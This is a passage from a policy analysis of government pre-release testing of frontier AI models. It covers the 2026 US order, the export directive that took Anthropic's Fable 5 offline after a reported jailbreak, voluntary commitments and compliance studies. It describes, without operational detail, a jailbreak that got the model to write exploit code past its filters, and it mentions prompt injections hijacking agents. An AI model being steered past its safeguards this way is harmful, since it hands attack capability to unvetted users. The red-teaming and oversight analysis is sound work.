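Some people in the security industry doubt that pre-release review is the right tool. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, called the order a meaningful first step but said attackers move at machine speed and the government at "bureaucracy speed". Randolph Barr of Cequence Security estimated that about a third of AI-related incidents come from problems specific to AI, such as poisoned data and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, which reports both views, argues that these risks develop after deployment and that no earlier review catches them.

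Testers can measure before release how easily hidden instructions hijack an agent, as Gray Swan did with Astra, and developers can then strengthen weak defences. But reviewers can't foresee every tool that customers will later connect to a model. A review before release may also come too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the accord doesn't specify when or on what grounds the government may intervene, or which tools it may use. Even a company that has followed the accord fully can't be sure that officials won't restrict its next model. Cato does like the accord's flexibility, and is glad that companies can choose auditors without a government licence.

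Those who want binding rules think both arrangements leave companies on "the honor system", in the words of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House. In a statement reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, she says the law should require the largest companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, submit to outside audits and let whistleblowers speak. She wants the federal government to accredit private organisations rather than verify every model itself. These organisations would work inside the companies and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short.

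Like the accord, Trahan's plan relies on private evaluators, but hers would need government accreditation and could report a serious problem to an authority with legal powers. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Trahan later criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise.

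## Why companies agree, and what the government can do when it disagrees

Showing an unreleased model to the government takes up engineers' time just before a launch and creates a risk of leaks. Developers agree anyway, partly because the tests are useful to them and partly because they want the government's goodwill. They got another reason in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models.

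### What companies gain

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and attackers, which a company can't buy.

A good result also helps a company's reputation. When Anthropic had to defend its safeguards in June 2026, it pointed out that the US government and UK AISI had helped test them. It later wrote that researchers at the US centre considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The centre is not known to have published a report on the model, so readers have only the company's word for this.

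Government contracts are another reason companies agree to inspection. A company that sells to a government has an interest in staying on good terms with it. The Pentagon, for example, signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. There is no public evidence, however, that a company has won a contract by opening its models to inspectors.

Companies may also hope to avoid a stricter rule. An early draft of the June order reportedly contained a mandatory 90-day review, and developers who cooperate can argue that such a review is unnecessary. This motive explains Anthropic's behaviour less well, since the company says it wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. A company can reasonably prefer a predictable law that also binds its competitors over an informal arrangement that officials can change quickly.

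Staying out becomes harder once most large developers take part. Ropes & Gray expects that companies outside the June framework may face informal pressure or reputational damage. It also expects that a widely used voluntary framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company.

### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

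According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that, according to a person close to the company, the government had also approved the release. The June order gave officials no formal power to approve releases, so the approval probably meant only that the officials involved had no objection.

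The day after the launch, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable's safeguards, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic instead attributes the government's action to a report by researchers at Amazon. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their information to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

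Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives conflicting accounts of the calls, all from unnamed people. A senior administration official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to this source, officials gave no details of the problem and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

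At 5:21 that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, the only way it saw to comply at once. Lutnick had not ordered a worldwide shutdown.

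Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for certain "trusted partners" that wanted to use Mythos 5, including more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, which makes sense because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

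### What the jailbreak did

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users of Fable 5 the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If so, anyone who learned the workaround could have used a public product to get abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted partners.

Anthropic describes something much less serious. The researchers asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

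The company had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It says Amazon's technique got the model to answer some of these borderline requests but none of the truly dangerous ones.

Anthropic's account is more detailed than the government's, but the company had a product to defend. Outsiders would need Amazon's prompts to repeat the comparison. The account also changed between 12 June, when Anthropic mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and 30 June, when it added the exploit code to its description.

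The settlement gives Anthropic's version some support. The company trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Officials who thought Fable's safeguards had failed altogether would probably have wanted more than a filter against one technique. But they also obtained promises about future models, which may have mattered more to them.

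### The legal authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. It does so in an "is-informed" letter, sent privately to that company.

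Neither provision seems to cover what Anthropic was doing. Fable's users send requests to a server and get answers back, without ever receiving a copy of the model. The department's export bureau had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Members of Congress had proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over such access, and this suggests they thought it had none. Also, the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown does accept that the fear of diversion to foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

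Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he may have left the court with little to decide, but the legal question could come up again with the next model.

Export law was also a strange way to deal with a jailbreak. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic trying to fix the model would have lost access.

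Few officials had to agree to the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that it had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said "is-informed" letters don't need their formal approval. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that the testing centre at NIST was responsible for assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer gives the centre a larger role than Transformer's reporting does, but it doesn't show that the centre found anything to justify the directive.

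### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick set out the terms of the settlement in his letter of 30 June. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", inform the government of malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Frenkel and Swanson, citing the letter in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, report that the Commerce Department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

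Anthropic published a more detailed list of promises on the same day. It said it would expand government partners' early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would also assign technical staff to work with the testers, provide computing power, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. The company described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and didn't call them conditions.

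The two documents overlap too much for the promises to be unrelated to the settlement. Before June, Anthropic could have ended its testing agreement without breaking a contract. It probably still can, but now Lutnick could respond by bringing back the controls. He wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the government's own order, which had disclaimed any power to require preclearance four weeks earlier.

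### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of trusted partners. It did so at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

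OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reports. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that there were 20 partners. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Automated Home.

A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The intervention doesn't mean that government testers had found a fault in the model. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for hacking in its own safety framework.

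Nothing published suggests that the government gave OpenAI a legal order. The company said it agreed because doing so was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Altman wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The preview meant 13 days without a general release, and the Fable shutdown lasted 19. If those days were all that mattered, accepting the preview would have made sense if OpenAI thought refusing had more than about a 68% chance (13 ÷ 19) of leading to a similar shutdown. In practice a much smaller chance would have been enough, because some customers could use GPT-5.6 during the preview, and nobody could know in advance that a shutdown would end after 19 days. Fear of a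 directive probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason, though. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic's relations with the government had broken down over a contract months before Fable 5. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026, the secretary of war designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. This designation let his department exclude the company's products from the department's contracts and those of its suppliers.

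Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck down the first and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the second, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and found no connection with the company's public advocacy.

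The courts reached different results partly because the first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority therefore required no hostile intent. For the majority, it was enough that Claude had refused some requests from researchers at one agency and might refuse again during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malice. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

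The designation did not concern inspection, but it shows how much leverage procurement can give the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* concludes that the government may now be able to use this statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions on its technology conflict with the government's stated needs. A developer that wants federal work has to take that into account in other negotiations, including those over testing.

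Contracts give the government less leverage over a company that has already lost its Pentagon work. Anthropic continued to let the government test its models after March, so contracts alone can't explain why it agreed.

### How voluntary the arrangements are

Some critics think inspection is voluntary only in form. The best evidence for this is an answer Kessler gave in July, when Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the House, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Kessler controls export licences, so he was in effect threatening to use them against companies that decline a voluntary process.

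Meta, however, has no announced testing agreement, and there is no public sign that the government has punished it for this. Anthropic received the directive even though it had let the government test Fable 5. According to the officials, the government punished it for responding badly to a reported weakness after the launch. Companies therefore can't rely on inspection to protect them, and a company with a less capable model may be able to skip it at little risk.

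The published memoranda bind no one. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 are more binding, because Lutnick attached a consequence to breaking them, but they are vague. Neither document specifies how many days of access the government gets, and Lutnick would decide whether Anthropic had kept its promises. His legal power to reimpose the controls could also be challenged.

American developers therefore face real pressure when the government fears what a particular model can do, but much less at other times. UK AISI is not backed by such powers. Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving the institute access, and faced no known penalty.

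### Disfavoured companies and emergencies

Pressure of this kind is open to abuse because officials choose when to apply it, and to whom. By the end of June the administration had taken three measures against two companies:

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Supply-chain-risk designation | Export licence requirement | Request for a limited preview |
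| Legal force | Binding under two statutes, one since rejected in court | Binding, on disputed authority | None |
| Concern | Limits on military use | Jailbreak of a released model | Hacking ability of an unreleased model |
| Effect | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts | Both models offline worldwide | About 20 customers at first |
| Duration | In force in part; Anthropic has challenged it | 18 days | 13 days |

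Anthropic, which had publicly defied the Pentagon, received two binding orders, while OpenAI received a request. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5, the government also left a competing model on the market that had the ability it was worried about. The California court's finding of retaliation makes this pattern harder to dismiss as chance.

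But the cases differed in ways that could explain much of the contrast. Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak, so they had less time than they did with GPT-5.6. The administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such feud. The evidence doesn't show that officials singled out Anthropic in June because of the March quarrel, but it does give other developers good reason to worry about offending officials.

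Members of Congress objected mainly to the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. A company can't tell whether it is getting equal treatment if it can't see the letter its competitor received.

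Defenders of the government's approach reply that it can't wait for Congress when a dangerous product is already on sale. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' abilities to nuclear weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*. If a jailbreak really let anyone use Mythos to break into hospitals, even a few days' delay could do great damage, and an existing law that fits badly would be better than none. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a choice between controlling too little, which may give adversaries military capabilities, and controlling too much, whose consequences it considers equally dire.

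The argument is sound for a true emergency, and even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process. Such an emergency justifies acting quickly, but not withholding the reasons from the company or leaving other developers to guess what would trigger the next letter. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

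Mayer Brown points to a partial remedy within existing law. Once the Commerce Department identifies which technical features of a model concern it, it could publish a temporary export control on every model with those features. Officials could still act within hours on a new danger, and developers would know in advance whether their models were likely to be restricted next.

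## How well the voluntary arrangements have held since 2023

Voluntary inspection can fail in three ways. Companies can stop giving inspectors what they promised, a government can close or neglect its testing body, or that body can lose the freedom to report what it finds. Since 2023, developers have given governments access to more of their unreleased models but have weakened some of their other safety promises. Both main testing bodies still exist, though the American one has faced much more difficulty than the British one.

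### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

When the Bletchley summit closed in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced a "historic agreement" on testing. According to The Independent, he said the public would no longer have to rely on technology companies "marking their own homework".

The chair's statement, which the UK government published the same day, is much weaker. The governments and companies present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside tests happen before and after release, and developers accepted responsibility for running their own tests. The participants called working together a "shared ambition". No company promised to hand over an unreleased model, so a developer could have refused without breaking the statement's terms, though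 refusing would have embarrassed Sunak.

At Seoul six months later, 16 companies accepted the more detailed Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Four of its eight paragraphs matter most for inspection:

| Paragraph | What the companies accepted | What it leaves open |
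|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment, and consider outside results, such as a home government's, "as appropriate" | Whether any government gets the model |
| IV | Not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds | Who checks the company's judgement |
| VII | Be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information | When they must publish |
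| VIII | Explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks | Whether outsiders take part |

Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, a company could comply by explaining that it had involved no government. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for most leading developers is the United States. The text therefore does not rule out what Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, which was to give American organisations access but release the model without first showing it to UK AISI.

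One obligation did have a deadline. Each company had to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it measures and limits severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

### Early access after Bletchley

In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, given Politico's report that three of four developers had yet to provide the early access they had agreed to. DSIT did not answer the question and said that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

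AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from about the same time, is more positive. The institute wrote that it had tested a frontier model before release and seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts can be right if one developer had given access and the others were still negotiating. The companies also had some excuse, because the institute was only about six months old and had to build its tests first.

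Access then improved. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and OpenAI's o1 later in the year. In November, officials said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Some of these were probably already on sale, since the institute had run a baseline exercise on publicly available models in April. In the US, the number of developers with announced testing agreements rose from two in 2024 to five in May 2026.

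### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. It published a short card 22 days later, and a document with details of specific evaluations on 28 April. The second document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI". But it also told TIME that it had shared this model with the institute only after release.

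Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is at issue. The Seoul text required it to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had already run safety tests. The text set no deadline for publishing the results. The lawmakers had a better case under paragraph VIII, because readers of the April document could not tell whether any government had taken part, and Google had earlier failed to answer a journalist who asked. UK AISI's late access to the model was a more serious problem for inspection, but it did not clearly breach the Bletchley or Seoul texts, since neither required Google to provide the model early.

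Google's main excuse was that the release was "experimental". Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company would publish a model card when the model went into full production. By then, Google had already made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to say which government bodies tested each release and when. That definition would close a loophole in the Seoul text, which never defines deployment.

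The complaint also covered an older pledge that Google and other companies made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell within that pledge.

Other developers also withheld or delayed safety reports in 2025. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model", and took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile building closer relationships with the testing bodies. Google DeepMind did the same that December, when it promised UK AISI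 "priority technical access" in its memorandum with the British government.

### What the compliance studies measured

Individual disputes don't show how well companies have kept their promises overall. Researchers have tried to measure this by scoring many companies against the same list.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the 2023 pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies that companies published after the Seoul summit. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) grades companies' safety more broadly, on subjects from current harms to governance. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

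| Study | Sample | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies that signed the White House commitments | 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each company had made public by the end of 2024 | Mean 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 published safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, using only the text of the frameworks | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
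| Future of Life Institute | Leading developers in the US, China and Europe | Average of grades from expert reviewers | Highest grade C+ (Anthropic) |

The 53% in the first study is only a rough measure of compliance. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence, although the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments. Some companies may therefore have scored low because they didn't publish what they had done. Other scores are too high. Companies that make no audio or images, for example, got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or about 76%, then settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the pledges, which would also make it hard for a government to show that a company had broken one.

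One indicator, sharing information with the government, bears directly on inspection. Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for it, because both had signed memoranda with the US centre. Google and Microsoft have since signed agreements, so by the same standard the number would now be four. This is progress, but companies get credit for signing, regardless of how many models they hand over or how early.

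Stelling and colleagues used stricter criteria, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop safety rules. They describe this benchmark as aspirational. The median score of 18% therefore shows how far AI companies are from mature industries, but is little evidence of whether they have kept their promises. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices. The scores are only as reliable as the judgement of SaferAI, the group behind the study, which had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

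The researchers found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had also weakened their policies without clear justification. For instance, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework that omitted them.

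Some signatories never published a framework. Four companies had joined the original 16, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 as having missed the commitment.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six, because it treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, but neither document is the kind the commitments describe. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. One of them is Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), whose GLM-5.2 the US centre tested in 2026.

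By July 2026 the strongest of the Seoul promises had also weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a revision is not automatically a breach. But this also means a company can rewrite its threshold when a model approaches it, so the promise does not firmly commit the company to stop.

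The same index gave OpenAI the top grade for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. Companies have evidently found it easier to let outsiders examine a model than to commit in advance to what they will do about the results.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher, rating voluntary commitments by frontier developers as failing on four of six dimensions of good governance. It describes self-reporting without external verification as the only form of accountability. That is too strong, since UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra contradicted OpenAI's own account of the model. The paper also claims that no institution can compel a developer to withdraw a model, but two months later the Commerce Department's licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

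### A parallel from the chemical industry

None of these studies shows whether signing a pledge made a company behave more safely than it would have otherwise. Researchers have tested that question in the chemical industry, where they could measure the results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and emergency planning. The association had no explicit penalties for members that did not follow the codes.

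Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' reported emissions. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and estimated the expected pollution for a plant of a given size and industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved relative to that expectation.

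King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that an industry will find it hard to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

Companies weren't assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study's comparison missed. Any similar study of AI would have the same limitation. AI inspection has two advantages over Responsible Care. Government testers can find faults that a company has not reported, and US officials have shown that they can put pressure on a developer.

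King and Lenox had a common measure for members and non-members of Responsible Care because the law required all large factories to report their emissions. Nobody has such a record for frontier models, and there are too few developers for a good statistical comparison, so outsiders might not be able to tell if AI companies behaved like the members of Responsible Care.

### How the American centre survived

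The American agreements have outlasted a compulsory reporting scheme that existed alongside them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

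The revocation ended the order's reporting duties, but Wang and colleagues note that it did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, and the US centre was testing both companies' safeguards later that year. One president had created the reporting duties by executive order, so the next could end them the same way. The memoranda lasted because the companies and the new administration both still wanted them. This case therefore doesn't show that voluntary arrangements generally last longer than compulsory ones.

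The new administration changed the centre's name and purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name and presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Besides serving as industry's point of contact, the centre took on the job of assessing foreign competitors, and the administration's AI Action Plan told it to lead evaluations related to national security. According to Tom's Hardware, however, its main work stayed much the same. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, was part of a change of wording across the executive branch, so it is weak evidence that the centre's work changed.

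Turnover among the centre's leaders has probably done more damage. In April 2026 the centre appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. The administration forced him out four days into the job. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the government. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post.

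Some concern about those ties was reasonable, since the director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors. But giving up the shares is the usual remedy for a financial conflict of interest, and officials could have examined his background before hiring him. The centre most needs specialists with experience at a leading developer, and others like him may now hesitate to take the same risk.

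His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had not had a permanent leader since, and that the head of NIST was also its acting director. Running NIST leaves the acting director less time to defend a small testing team in Washington.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the May 2026 agreements from its website. Nobody reported that the agreements themselves had ended, and the centre continued to evaluate models while it had paused its public reports. But the agreements are unpublished, so the announcement was the main official evidence that they existed, and the public might not find out if the government ended one without saying so.

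### The British institute under two governments

UK AISI has had steadier government support. A Conservative government founded it in November 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak committed to investing in AI safety for the rest of the decade, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 general election and has since increased its budget.

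The new British government renamed the institute, replacing "safety" with "security" four months before "safety" was also removed from the American centre's name. But the institute kept publishing research on models' behaviour as well as on hacking and weapons, so the change of name was not decisive in Britain, just as it was not in the US.

UK AISI has no more legal protection than the American centre. Peter Kyle said during the election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, and he became technology secretary after the election. But by February 2025, according to TIME, the government had delayed its plans for AI legislation, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration. The institute has survived because both main parties found it useful.

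### Who the American centre answers to

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. The article cites two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

The report is worth taking seriously, but much remains uncertain. Its two anonymous sources had both left the government, and an informal arrangement may leave no document to check. The account is consistent with what CNA had reported in October, that officials from the testing agency were to move to the White House. It also fits the earlier halt in public reports, which reportedly came from White House officials too.

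Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do the centre's work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter that the executive branch decides in secret. He thought consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would get less attention as a result.

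Others think that a closer relationship with the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is plausible, because the centre is small and officials elsewhere have often ignored it. Testers may also achieve more if their warnings reach the president's staff the same day than if they publish careful reports that nobody in power reads.

The White House also wants American AI companies to succeed and has disputes with some of them. The officials who receive the centre's findings might therefore prefer to keep quiet about a serious fault in a favoured company's model, or might exaggerate a small one in Anthropic's. Neither has been documented, and the centre was never fully independent. It already answered to the commerce secretary, whose department held back the DeepSeek-R1 results for months before anyone reported a White House connection.

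Testers can also lose independence to the companies they inspect. In *Safety first?*, a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, many evaluators said that current testing methods suit companies better than they suit regulators or the public. An inspector who needs a company's permission has a reason to choose tests the company will accept. UK AISI has resisted this pressure to some extent by publishing unflattering results about OpenAI's Astra. It also disclosed its own failure to control agents in July 2026.

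Joint work gives outsiders one way to notice political interference. If both governments test the same model and publish their results separately, readers could see where the American report was softer than the British one. The two bodies' joint reports since 2025 have concerned a Chinese model, Kimi K3, which neither government had much reason to treat leniently.

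## How inspection under law differs

Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand access to frontier models and fine developers that refuse. Three American states have passed laws on severe AI risks, but these rely on disclosure and, in Illinois, on private audits. China requires a security assessment before a chatbot's public launch, mainly to control the content of its answers.

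### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models directly, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

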